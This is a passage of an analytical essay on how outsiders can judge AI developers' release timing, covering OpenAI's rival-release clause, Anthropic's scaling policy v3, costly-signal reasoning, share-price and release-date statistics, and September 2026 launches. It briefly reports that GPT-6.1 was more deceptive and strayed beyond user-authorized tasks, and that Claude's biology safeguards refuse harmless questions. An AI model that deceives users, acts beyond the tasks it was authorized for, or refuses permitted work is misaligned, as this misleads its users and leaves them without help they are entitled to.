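OpenAI's own pause also tests the argument. By the 2023 reasoning, holding back the largest training run while new chips keep arriving adds to the surplus and reduces safety. In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI mentions great expense and delays to research but not this safety risk. A pause of a few weeks may be too short to matter, or OpenAI may no longer give the argument much weight. In the second case, the argument shouldn't count in favor of earlier releases either.

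### The rival-release clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer has a model with dangerous abilities there and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back that up.

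Fortune (2025) reported immediate objections to the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks. The obvious worry is a race to the bottom, which OpenAI named in the clause as its reason for keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This condition does stop companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but it measures OpenAI against the company with the weakest safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, the others could all settle just above the most careless one.

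OpenAI's best defense is that if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to attack a power grid, strict limits on OpenAI's model may inconvenience honest users without preventing any attacks. That can be true, but it concerns only the harm a release would add, and the clause doesn't require a similar assessment of the added benefit. If the rival's model is just as useful to attackers, it is probably also useful to the honest users OpenAI wants to reach sooner.

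OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new rules, describes the clause as applying when a rival "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself refers to a rival that might "develop or release" one, which is broader and much harder for outsiders to check. Rivals' models can also influence a decision without this clause. OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires a public acknowledgment only when OpenAI formally lowers the requirements, so a rival's release could change the outcome of an ordinary decision without an announcement.

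The clause does very well on the test of timing. OpenAI published it before having any occasion to use it, telling everyone in advance that its safeguards might depend on its competitors. If OpenAI ever releases a model sooner by invoking the clause, that release will be competitive haste by definition, and a public statement will prove it. The release could still be justified if the added harm really is small.

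It is unclear whether the clause will survive. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced on August 18 that it was revising the framework, most of which dates to December 2023. In its statement that day, OpenAI neither invoked nor withdrew the clause. When OpenAI declared Astra critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, so the clause was apparently in force when Astra came out. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

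In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update. OpenAI can fairly point out that it tightened its monitoring and security in the meantime, which matters more than a document's wording. But outsiders still had to judge the first critical model by rules that OpenAI had already called inadequate for such models.

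### Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original September 2023 version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

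Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the second list. It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier, which is a collective action problem.

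An appendix ties delay to Anthropic's position in the race. It relies on a definition of a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
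| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

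The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers the situation the other three leave out. The models of release races predict the most haste in this situation. It covers more cases than it appears to, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors before either of the first two commitments applies. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information. In the terms of the *McDonnell Douglas* steps, the burden of proof falls on whoever argues for delay.

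Anthropic has since clarified, in April 2026, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In version 3.4, from July, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But every company is free to pause, and outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider doing so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, maintains that such specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that public goals work better. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether the earlier promises to delay "if needed" meant delaying even if rivals didn't. One thought it would be strange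 if the promises had contained an unstated exception for that case.

Anthropic's own account supports that reading. In version 3, it describes the old policy as a commitment to acceptable risk regardless of what other developers did. That description slightly overstates the change, because the exception that version 3 made central had been in a footnote since October 2024. The footnote said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a reckless competitor passed a danger threshold first, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

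Changed facts can change a company's reasons, but that reply needs care here because Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen." Its forecast had changed, and perhaps also its view of what governments would do. Acting on a forecast is legitimate, and it is better to announce the rule before it is needed than on launch day. But outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can check whether a rival has released an unsafe model, and this forecast gives Anthropic more freedom to keep up with its competitors.

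In one respect, the new policy gives outsiders more evidence. Anthropic must publish regular reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the risk anyway, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic would then have to put in writing that competition was part of its reason. The reports come out every three to six months rather than with each launch, although Anthropic must also discuss how any significantly more capable model changes its assessment.

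### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

A separate dispute is over whether Anthropic ever promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it presented the model as better than its rivals' on most common tests, which surprised several people. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy against advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in October 2022. He thought Anthropic would build the strongest models for its safety research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first.

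The written evidence is weaker. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and begun to deploy it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Neither statement commits Anthropic to anything about later models. Some employees later said that the restraint had been a priority at the time but not a policy.

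Anthropic's defenders think its critics are treating a statement of current intentions as a promise. The critics answer that people who spoke to different employees over several years all came away with the same belief, and that this belief was useful to a company looking for staff and investors. On this evidence, Anthropic probably let an expectation form without making a binding promise. It still did badly on constancy, because it could have announced the change of course when it launched Claude 3 and given good reasons for it, such as the need for revenue and for frontier models to study.

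Anthropic's 2026 policy, like the restraint people remember from 2022, calls for holding back mainly while the company is ahead. In 2022, Anthropic kept a finished chatbot off the market, a decision Amodei has since listed among choices that cost the company money.

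## Choices that cost a company something

Any company can give good reasons for its release dates, so outsiders tend to put more weight on what it has been willing to give up. Economists call a sacrifice that reveals intent a costly signal. A sacrifice reveals intent only if an insincere company would lose more by making it than a sincere one would, because a company that cares only about its image may also be willing to accept a large loss.

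### When a sacrifice reveals intent

Suppose two companies have each finished a model and could spend six more weeks on its safeguards. One cares about the people the model might harm, while the other only wants to look as if it does. The delay costs the sincere company c_S and the insincere one c_I, and a reputation for caution is worth R to either of them. Outsiders can tell the companies apart if

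c_S < R < c_I,

because then only the sincere company gains by delaying.

Suppose a six-week delay costs either company $500 million in sales. The sincere company values preventing harm during that time at $300 million, so its net cost is $200 million, while the insincere company bears the full $500 million. If the reputation gained by delaying is worth $400 million, the sincere company would come out $200 million ahead and the insincere one would lose $100 million, so only the sincere company delays. If the reputation is worth $600 million, the insincere company would also gain $100 million by delaying. Both companies then delay, and outsiders can't tell from the delay which one is sincere, even though each has given up $500 million in sales.

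R can be large because several audiences reward caution at once. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, their workers, governments, universities and think tanks as one system through which such signals travel. A single announcement may help a company recruit researchers, reassure customers and make regulators more lenient.

How much a sacrifice reveals depends on what the company expected to lose and gain when it decided. If it expected to lose little, the sacrifice is weak evidence, even if the company later lost a lot. A sacrifice is better evidence if the company made it quietly and outsiders found out by accident, since the company can't have expected much of a reward.

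A delay can be evidence against competitive haste, but it can't support a claim of urgent benefit, because a company that thought people needed its model now would think that waiting harms them. To support that claim, a company could give the model free to the people who need it most and hold back the paid version. A company that was only trying to beat its competitors would have little reason to do that.

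### The first Claude and ChatGPT

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). It distinguishes four kinds of cost:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are part of the price from the start, such as money spent on testing facilities.
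- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the company may recover them. Research into models that people can interpret more easily is one example, since it may also lead to better products.

One of the study's cases is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The study contrasts this with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which seemed to push other companies into cutting corners. It classes Anthropic's loss as an installment cost, since every month off the market meant another month without sales. (One of the study's authors, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticizing a company she helped to govern.)

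A company may also delay a release because it isn't ready. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by spring 2022, but it was a start-up about a year old, and releasing a product also requires enough chips to serve customers and staff to support them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and a delay caused by a shortage of chips or staff would be an unintentional one.

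The dates suggest that Anthropic was at least partly unready. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic no longer had to worry about going first, but it took another three and a half months to open Claude to customers, on March 14, 2023. If Claude had been ready since the summer and Anthropic was only waiting for someone else to move, it could have launched in December. Anthropic may have spent some of the extra time on safety tests, though.

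It is also unclear how much Anthropic expected the delay to cost. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic can hardly have known in mid-2022 how much money it was giving up. The delay probably cost it a great deal, but that loss is weak evidence of what it was prepared to sacrifice when it decided to wait. Internal plans from 2022 with a launch date and a sales forecast would be much better evidence.

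### Amodei's nine decisions

On October 21, 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes several of the nine, which differ in what outsiders can check.

| Decision | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
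|---|---|---|
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 | When the public got access | Whether the models were otherwise ready in February, and how much of its lead Anthropic lost |
| Strict safeguards on biology | Whether Claude refuses harmless questions | How many customers left because of it |
| Helping to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law | Anthropic's public support | What the law costs Anthropic beyond what it already did |
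| Refusing customers under Chinese control | The terms of sale | How much those customers would have spent |

In every row, outsiders can see the decision but mostly have to take the company's word for the loss. In September 2025, for example, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that turning away Chinese-controlled customers would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish audited accounts, but these leave out the sales it refused, which nobody audits.

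Even a verified loss is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have avoided it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the weakest of the four examples by this test. Anthropic had already published the kind of safety framework the law requires, and the law also applies to its rivals, so a company that cared only about profit might have supported it too. Refusing Chinese-controlled customers may have earned Anthropic goodwill in Washington, and it has little to do with when the company releases its models.

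The biology safeguards are better evidence. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The company accepts this disadvantage every day and could reduce it at any time by loosening the safeguards. Biologists who use Claude would probably notice, so outsiders could find out. A profit-seeking company would also want to stop terrorists from using its product, but it would have less reason to accept so many refusals of harmless questions.

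The Mythos decision bears most directly on timing. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up a significant part of a several-month lead, which is what a company in a race should be least willing to do.

Amodei also chose which decisions to list. Calvin had made his own list, which according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) included computing deals worth $500 billion, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and changes to its safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's employees would see the same conduct at OpenAI as proof of greed. Nine sacrifices would be impressive out of ten conflicts between safety and revenue, but much less so out of a hundred. To judge Anthropic fairly, outsiders would need a list of all the conflicts, including those in which Anthropic chose revenue.

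In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't. He thinks that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and circumstances may have forced that decision too. Outsiders can't easily estimate what the pause cost. They also can't tell how much it delayed Astra without knowing the launch date OpenAI first planned.

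A company that cared only about profit might have paused too. After the Hugging Face breach in July, a second breach could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to lawsuits or government action. Continuing without stronger safeguards would also have broken OpenAI's published rules. Two weeks of partial training may have been a small loss compared with those risks, which would make c_I low and the pause only modest evidence of sincerity.

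The second delay began on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release it in October. Customers got a successor to the existing Astra when GPT-6.2 came out in November, so they waited at most two months longer than planned and probably about one. The delay cost OpenAI roughly the extra business that a better model would have brought in during that time. This was probably less than the cost of delaying a first launch, because the existing Astra was under four weeks old and still selling as OpenAI's newest model.

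The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. These faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so even a purely commercial company had reason to fix them. A company shows more about its intentions when it holds back a model that customers would like but that endangers other people. By this standard, the August pause is the better evidence of the two, since Astra's hacking abilities mainly threatened people who weren't OpenAI's customers.

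### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, but news reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay in training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay in releasing the latest model.

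Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three separate delays:

1. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions.
2. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests.
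3. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage that applies the six weeks to the first delay. Johnson quotes the passage on the other two delays, which gives no length for either. So Anthropic delayed both training and release, but outsiders know the length of only the first delay, which costs the least right away because a model whose training hasn't begun has no customers to lose. The pause in general release would cost sales at once, but Amodei didn't name the models concerned in the passage Johnson quotes.

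Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that rate, stopping all work for six weeks would have set Anthropic back about as much as stopping for twelve weeks the year before.

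But Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the delay, though far from all of it, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how long the postponement puts off dangerous capabilities. The median result was only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. This bears more on how much Anthropic is sacrificing than on how useful the postponement is, because the company could still use the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

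Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore accepting a small part of the delay it wants for every company, as one would expect from a company that would slow down if its rivals did. Lifland's model suggests that even a 14-day wait, if Anthropic consistently kept to it, would slow progress more than the pretraining delay.

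The staff transfers may be the biggest sacrifice in the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of them came from the teams that build and run its models. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced a pause without moving its best engineers.

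One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such an egregious deception that someone inside would reveal it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright fake, but less against exaggeration. If Anthropic had tentatively scheduled the next run for mid-December, a delay "from November to January" would be an exaggeration, and few employees would risk their jobs to expose it. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule could check whether the stated delay was accurate.

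The announcement constrains Anthropic a little. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safety and security progress wasn't satisfactory by January. If it resumes on time without explaining what improved, critics can cite that statement. But Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, so it can resume without breaking its word.

### What one day's share price can show

Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when Amodei published the essay. Its shares rose about 7% at the open that morning, as Nolan reported, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45. It seems odd to call something a sacrifice when it made the company's shareholders richer.

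To find out how much one piece of news moved a share price, economists subtract the change they would have expected without it:

unexplained change = actual change − β × market change,

where β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With β = 1 the unexplained rise is 14.4%, and with β = 2 it is 13%. Either figure looks large, but a stock with only six earlier days of trading has no reliable β and no normal range of daily movement to compare them with.

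Anthropic's share price had swung widely in those six days. The company sold its shares at $83, the first trade was at $111.50, and the price soon reached $115, according to *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026). By Thanksgiving it was back at about $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that it rose 11% on the Friday before the announcement. The 7% rise on Monday morning was therefore smaller than Friday's gain, which came before investors had an essay to react to.

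Investors also had other news on Monday. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) linked the morning's rise to rumors that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations and to an analyst's forecast of about 10% growth that month. Over the weekend, people in the industry had shared rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The essay also proposed new laws, which investors may have liked or disliked regardless of the delay.

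A single day's share price can't show how much of the change came from the delay. If the revenue rumors alone would have pushed the shares up 20%, the shares could have risen even though investors saw the delay as a serious loss, so the rise is compatible with a real sacrifice. A sharp fall on a day with no other news would have been more informative, because it would have shown that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

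If investors did reward the delay, though, even a small reward would have covered its cost. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, or some $9 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would lose a little over $900 million in sales. The day's rise in the share price added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, based on the share count implied by 金融界's figures. If even 1% of that came from the delay, shareholders gained about twice what the company lost in sales.

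In that case R was far above c_I, and a company with no interest in safety would have delayed too if it had foreseen the reward. But Anthropic may not have foreseen it. If its managers expected investors to punish the delay and went ahead anyway, that would be good evidence of sincerity. Outsiders would need records from before the announcement to know what the managers expected.

Investors could have good reasons to welcome a delay. Stolen weights or a serious accident would cost Anthropic far more than it would earn from six weeks of extra sales. Investors may also have hoped that rivals would follow, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies earn more when all of them slow down together. These financial motives don't count against the delay. If it keeps a dangerous model from thieves, people are safer even if Anthropic's shareholders profit.

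## What release dates show

Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for how much harm a delay caused, but they can check a launch date themselves. A launch days after a rival's suggests a response to it, but how strongly depends partly on how often launches would fall that close together if companies ignored each other.

### Eight releases and their nearest rivals

Zhang and colleagues dated frontier releases over 116 weeks between February 2024 and May 2026, using OpenRouter's records and Artificial Analysis's list of release dates. They call a version "frontier" if, at release, it is among the most capable tenth of all versions on the market. Thirty versions qualified, including eight from Anthropic, which earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks. Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's.

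Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic was responding to its rivals, but they don't estimate how short the gap would have been by chance. Their figures allow a rough estimate. The other developers released 22 frontier versions in 116 weeks, so about 19% of weeks had one. If Anthropic had picked its weeks at random, the chance of a rival's release in the same week or the week before would have been 1 − 0.81² = 34%, and the median gap would have been about three weeks. Eight random releases would still have a median gap of a week or less about 11% of the time. The short gap is some evidence that the dates were linked, but eight releases are too few to be sure.

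The release dates are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues date a version from its official release or its first week of traffic on OpenRouter, whichever came first. Developers sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under another name before launching it, so the first traffic may come well before the launch. Because the median gap is one week, moving a few dates by a week could change the result.

Zhang and colleagues report how soon Anthropic released after its rivals, but not how soon rivals released after Anthropic. Knowing the second gap would also help, because a company that responds to its rivals should release soon after them but not especially soon before them. If both gaps were short, something was probably leading all the companies to release around the same time.

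### Choosing the rival afterwards

The chance of a coincidence also depends on how many companies count as rivals. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracked eight leading AI developers on 24 benchmarks and found that a typical developer beat its own best score every 2.5 to 3.3 months. If seven rivals each release at that pace, on days unrelated to one another, a company that picks its launch day at random will often land near one of them:

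| | Within two days of a release | Within a week of a release |
|---|---|---|
| One rival named in advance | 4–5% | 13–17% |
| Any of seven rivals | 24–31% | 63–73% |

If a critic looks at the release dates first and then names a rival that fits them, the second row applies, even though the critic argues as if the first row did.

The worked example of updating the odds used a 30% chance that a company acting for its users would launch within a week of a rival. With seven active rivals, that chance is about two thirds. Seeing such a launch would then raise the odds of haste by a factor of only about 1.5, even if a hasty company always launched within a week of a rival.

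### Why launches bunch without a race

These calculations assume that releases are independent, but companies can release models around the same time for reasons other than racing. They buy advanced chips from the same few suppliers, so when a new generation of chips arrives, several companies can finish larger models within months of each other. They avoid launching during holidays, and they like to have something new to show at developer conferences.

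New methods also spread quickly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under a license that let almost anyone use and adapt them. By late February, Anthropic had released a successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rivals had released comparable models in the same weeks. R1 could have contributed to this by alarming American companies into launching sooner or by showing them how to build such models, but release dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

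Even a launch that clearly responds to a rival may not be hasty. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The conference date had been public for months, so OpenAI may well have chosen the day to upstage Google. But if the model was ready in April and OpenAI saved it for that week, competition delayed the release.

Outsiders also need to decide which date to compare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four for each model: when the developer announces it, when customers can use it on the developer's machines, when the developer releases the weights, and when particular groups can actually use it. OpenAI released GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing it, so a rival's launch in between would count as a response if outsiders used the announcement date and as a provocation if they used the release date.

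### Did the date move after a surprise?

A better test is whether a company changes its plans when a rival does something unexpected. Suppose a company plans to launch a coding model on June 30 and a speech model on July 10. On June 1 a rival launches a coding model that nobody expected. The company then releases its own coding model 20 days early and its speech model 5 days late. The speech model gives an idea of how the company's schedule was slipping in general, so the estimated effect of the rival's launch is

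(−20) − (+5) = −25 days.

The company seems to have brought the coding model forward by 25 days. But if it did so by moving engineers off the speech model, the rival also caused the speech model's five-day delay, and the true figure is 20 days.

The AI market has almost no periods without competing releases, so the two products have to stand in for periods with and without competition. Zhang and colleagues found only three windows in their data in which no frontier model faced a comparable release within two weeks.

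Outsiders can run this test only if they know the launch date the company had planned before the surprise, and companies rarely publish that date. Outsiders would learn more from a leaked schedule from the month before a launch than from years of launch dates.

### Rewards for being early

If developers lose nothing by being late, they have little reason to race. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, tried to measure the penalty for lateness on Hugging Face, where developers publish adapted versions of base models that others have released. They collected records of about 2.6 million models on February 3, 2026. From these they selected the 100 most downloaded base models released in each month of 2024, along with the adapted versions that appeared within a year of each base model's release. After removing versions with very few downloads or likes, they had 66,935 adapted models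 built on 805 base models.

They measure quality by the number of "likes" an adapted version gets from users. They relate the logarithm of that number to four things: the days between the base model's release and the adapted version's, the number of other versions of the same base model released that week, the base model's downloads, and the adapted version's downloads. With the others held constant, a version released 30 days later had about 3% fewer likes, and one released in a week with twice as many competitors had about 4.5% fewer. The link between later release and fewer likes appeared in 11 of the 12 monthly groups of base models. The link between more competitors and fewer likes appeared in 10, though it was often too small to distinguish from chance.

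Liu and colleagues treat these results as consistent with a race to the bottom, in which developers sacrifice quality for speed. But they recorded every model's total likes on a single day in 2026. A version of a January 2024 base model published immediately had about two years to collect likes, while one published a year later had about one. For versions of the same base model, each extra day of preparation is also one day less online, so the regression can't separate a penalty for being late from the effect of having less time to be noticed. Controlling for downloads helps a little, since downloads also build up over time, but they partly measure the same popularity as likes.

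The result is also the opposite of what a race to the bottom would predict. If rushing harmed quality and users noticed, the versions that took longer should have had more likes. At most, the study suggests that being early attracts attention, which gives developers a reason to hurry. It doesn't measure whether they hurried or whether hurrying made their models worse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that likes are no substitute for tests of performance or safety.

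### Speed and quality in structural biology

Liu and colleagues borrowed their framework from Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025), which has much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The archive is useful for studying races because it records when a team collected its data and deposited the structure. Standard checks also measure how well each structure fits the data and the known rules of chemistry, so researchers don't need to rely on popularity to judge quality.

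Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein to estimate how important its structure looked before anyone had solved it. More teams worked on the structures that looked important. Those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality structures.

Difficulty could also explain this pattern, since important proteins may be harder to solve. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose funders paid them to fill gaps in the archive and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, these groups should also have produced worse structures for important proteins. The pattern was much weaker among them, which suggests that competition caused a good part of it.

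An outsider could make the same comparison in AI if some developers of similar models had little to gain from being first. A university or a government laboratory might qualify, though few of them can train a frontier model. Models that a large company builds for internal use might be a better comparison.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied haste caused by deadlines rather than competition. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency aims to decide on their applications by set deadlines. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

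| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of a withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. The intervals are wide because few drugs had problems, so reclassifying a handful could change the results a lot.

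FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained errors and that they didn't find the association when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and a different group again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines.

Even with correct dates, the other difficulty would remain. The FDA may take longest to review the drugs that worry it most. Approvals of those drugs would then cluster at the deadline, and the drugs would have more problems later, even if nobody had rushed. Drugs approved shortly after a deadline make a better comparison, because their reviews were also long.

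### Comparing rushed and unrushed AI models

The same method could show whether haste makes AI models worse. A researcher would sort releases into rushed and unrushed by some fact unrelated to the model's quality, then count the defects found in, say, the next 90 days. One such fact is whether a rival made a surprise launch shortly before the release. Another is whether the release was timed to the company's own conference, since that date is fixed months ahead and may arrive before the model is ready. Sorting by conference would measure the effect of haste in general, not of competition. Defects could include successful attacks on the safeguards, withdrawn features and corrections to the system card, like the two OpenAI made to Astra's in September 2026.

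The number of defects found also depends on how many people look for them. A frontier model attracts millions of users and many professional attackers, so it may have more known defects than an obscure model even if it is better made. Running the same set of attacks on every model at launch would avoid this problem.

Frontier releases are also scarce. Suppose 20% of rushed releases and 10% of unrushed ones have a serious defect. A researcher would need about 200 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, but Zhang and colleagues counted only 30 frontier releases in total over more than two years. Researchers would need fewer releases if they used a graded measure, such as the share of attacks that succeed, instead of counting serious defects.

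### September 2026 in order

GPT-6 Astra was one of several releases in September 2026 that looked like moves in a race. The main events were these:

- September 1: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1, as iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported. OpenAI described its preparations for Astra on the same day.
- September 3: OpenAI began to release Astra and said that it surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor.
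- September 12: Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down.
- September 18: Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra.
- September 22: Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Minutes later, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

The first two launches don't show who was reacting to whom. OpenAI can't have built and tested Astra in the two days after Fable 5.1 came out, so at most it changed the launch day in response. It could have been hurrying for months because it expected a launch like Anthropic's, but the two-day gap is no evidence of that. Anthropic could equally have been hurrying. News reports in August had made clear that Astra was coming, and a company that wants to call its model the world's most advanced has good reason to launch first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called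 the pair the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work, and two days later OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model.

The Reuters report is better evidence because it concerns Anthropic's reasons. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), as carried by The Straits Times, cites three sources who linked the possible launch to OpenAI's momentum since Astra. Anthropic did face competitive pressure. Astra had about 13% of the business AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracked, against about 8% for Claude Fable. OpenRouter's customers had just spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, for the first time in over two and a half years. Some investors were reconsidering Anthropic's position shortly before its planned IPO.

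But the sources were anonymous, Anthropic declined to comment, and the company hadn't yet made the decision the report described. One source said Anthropic was still evaluating the model's safety as part of that decision. The report also doesn't say when Anthropic would have launched the model if Astra had never appeared.

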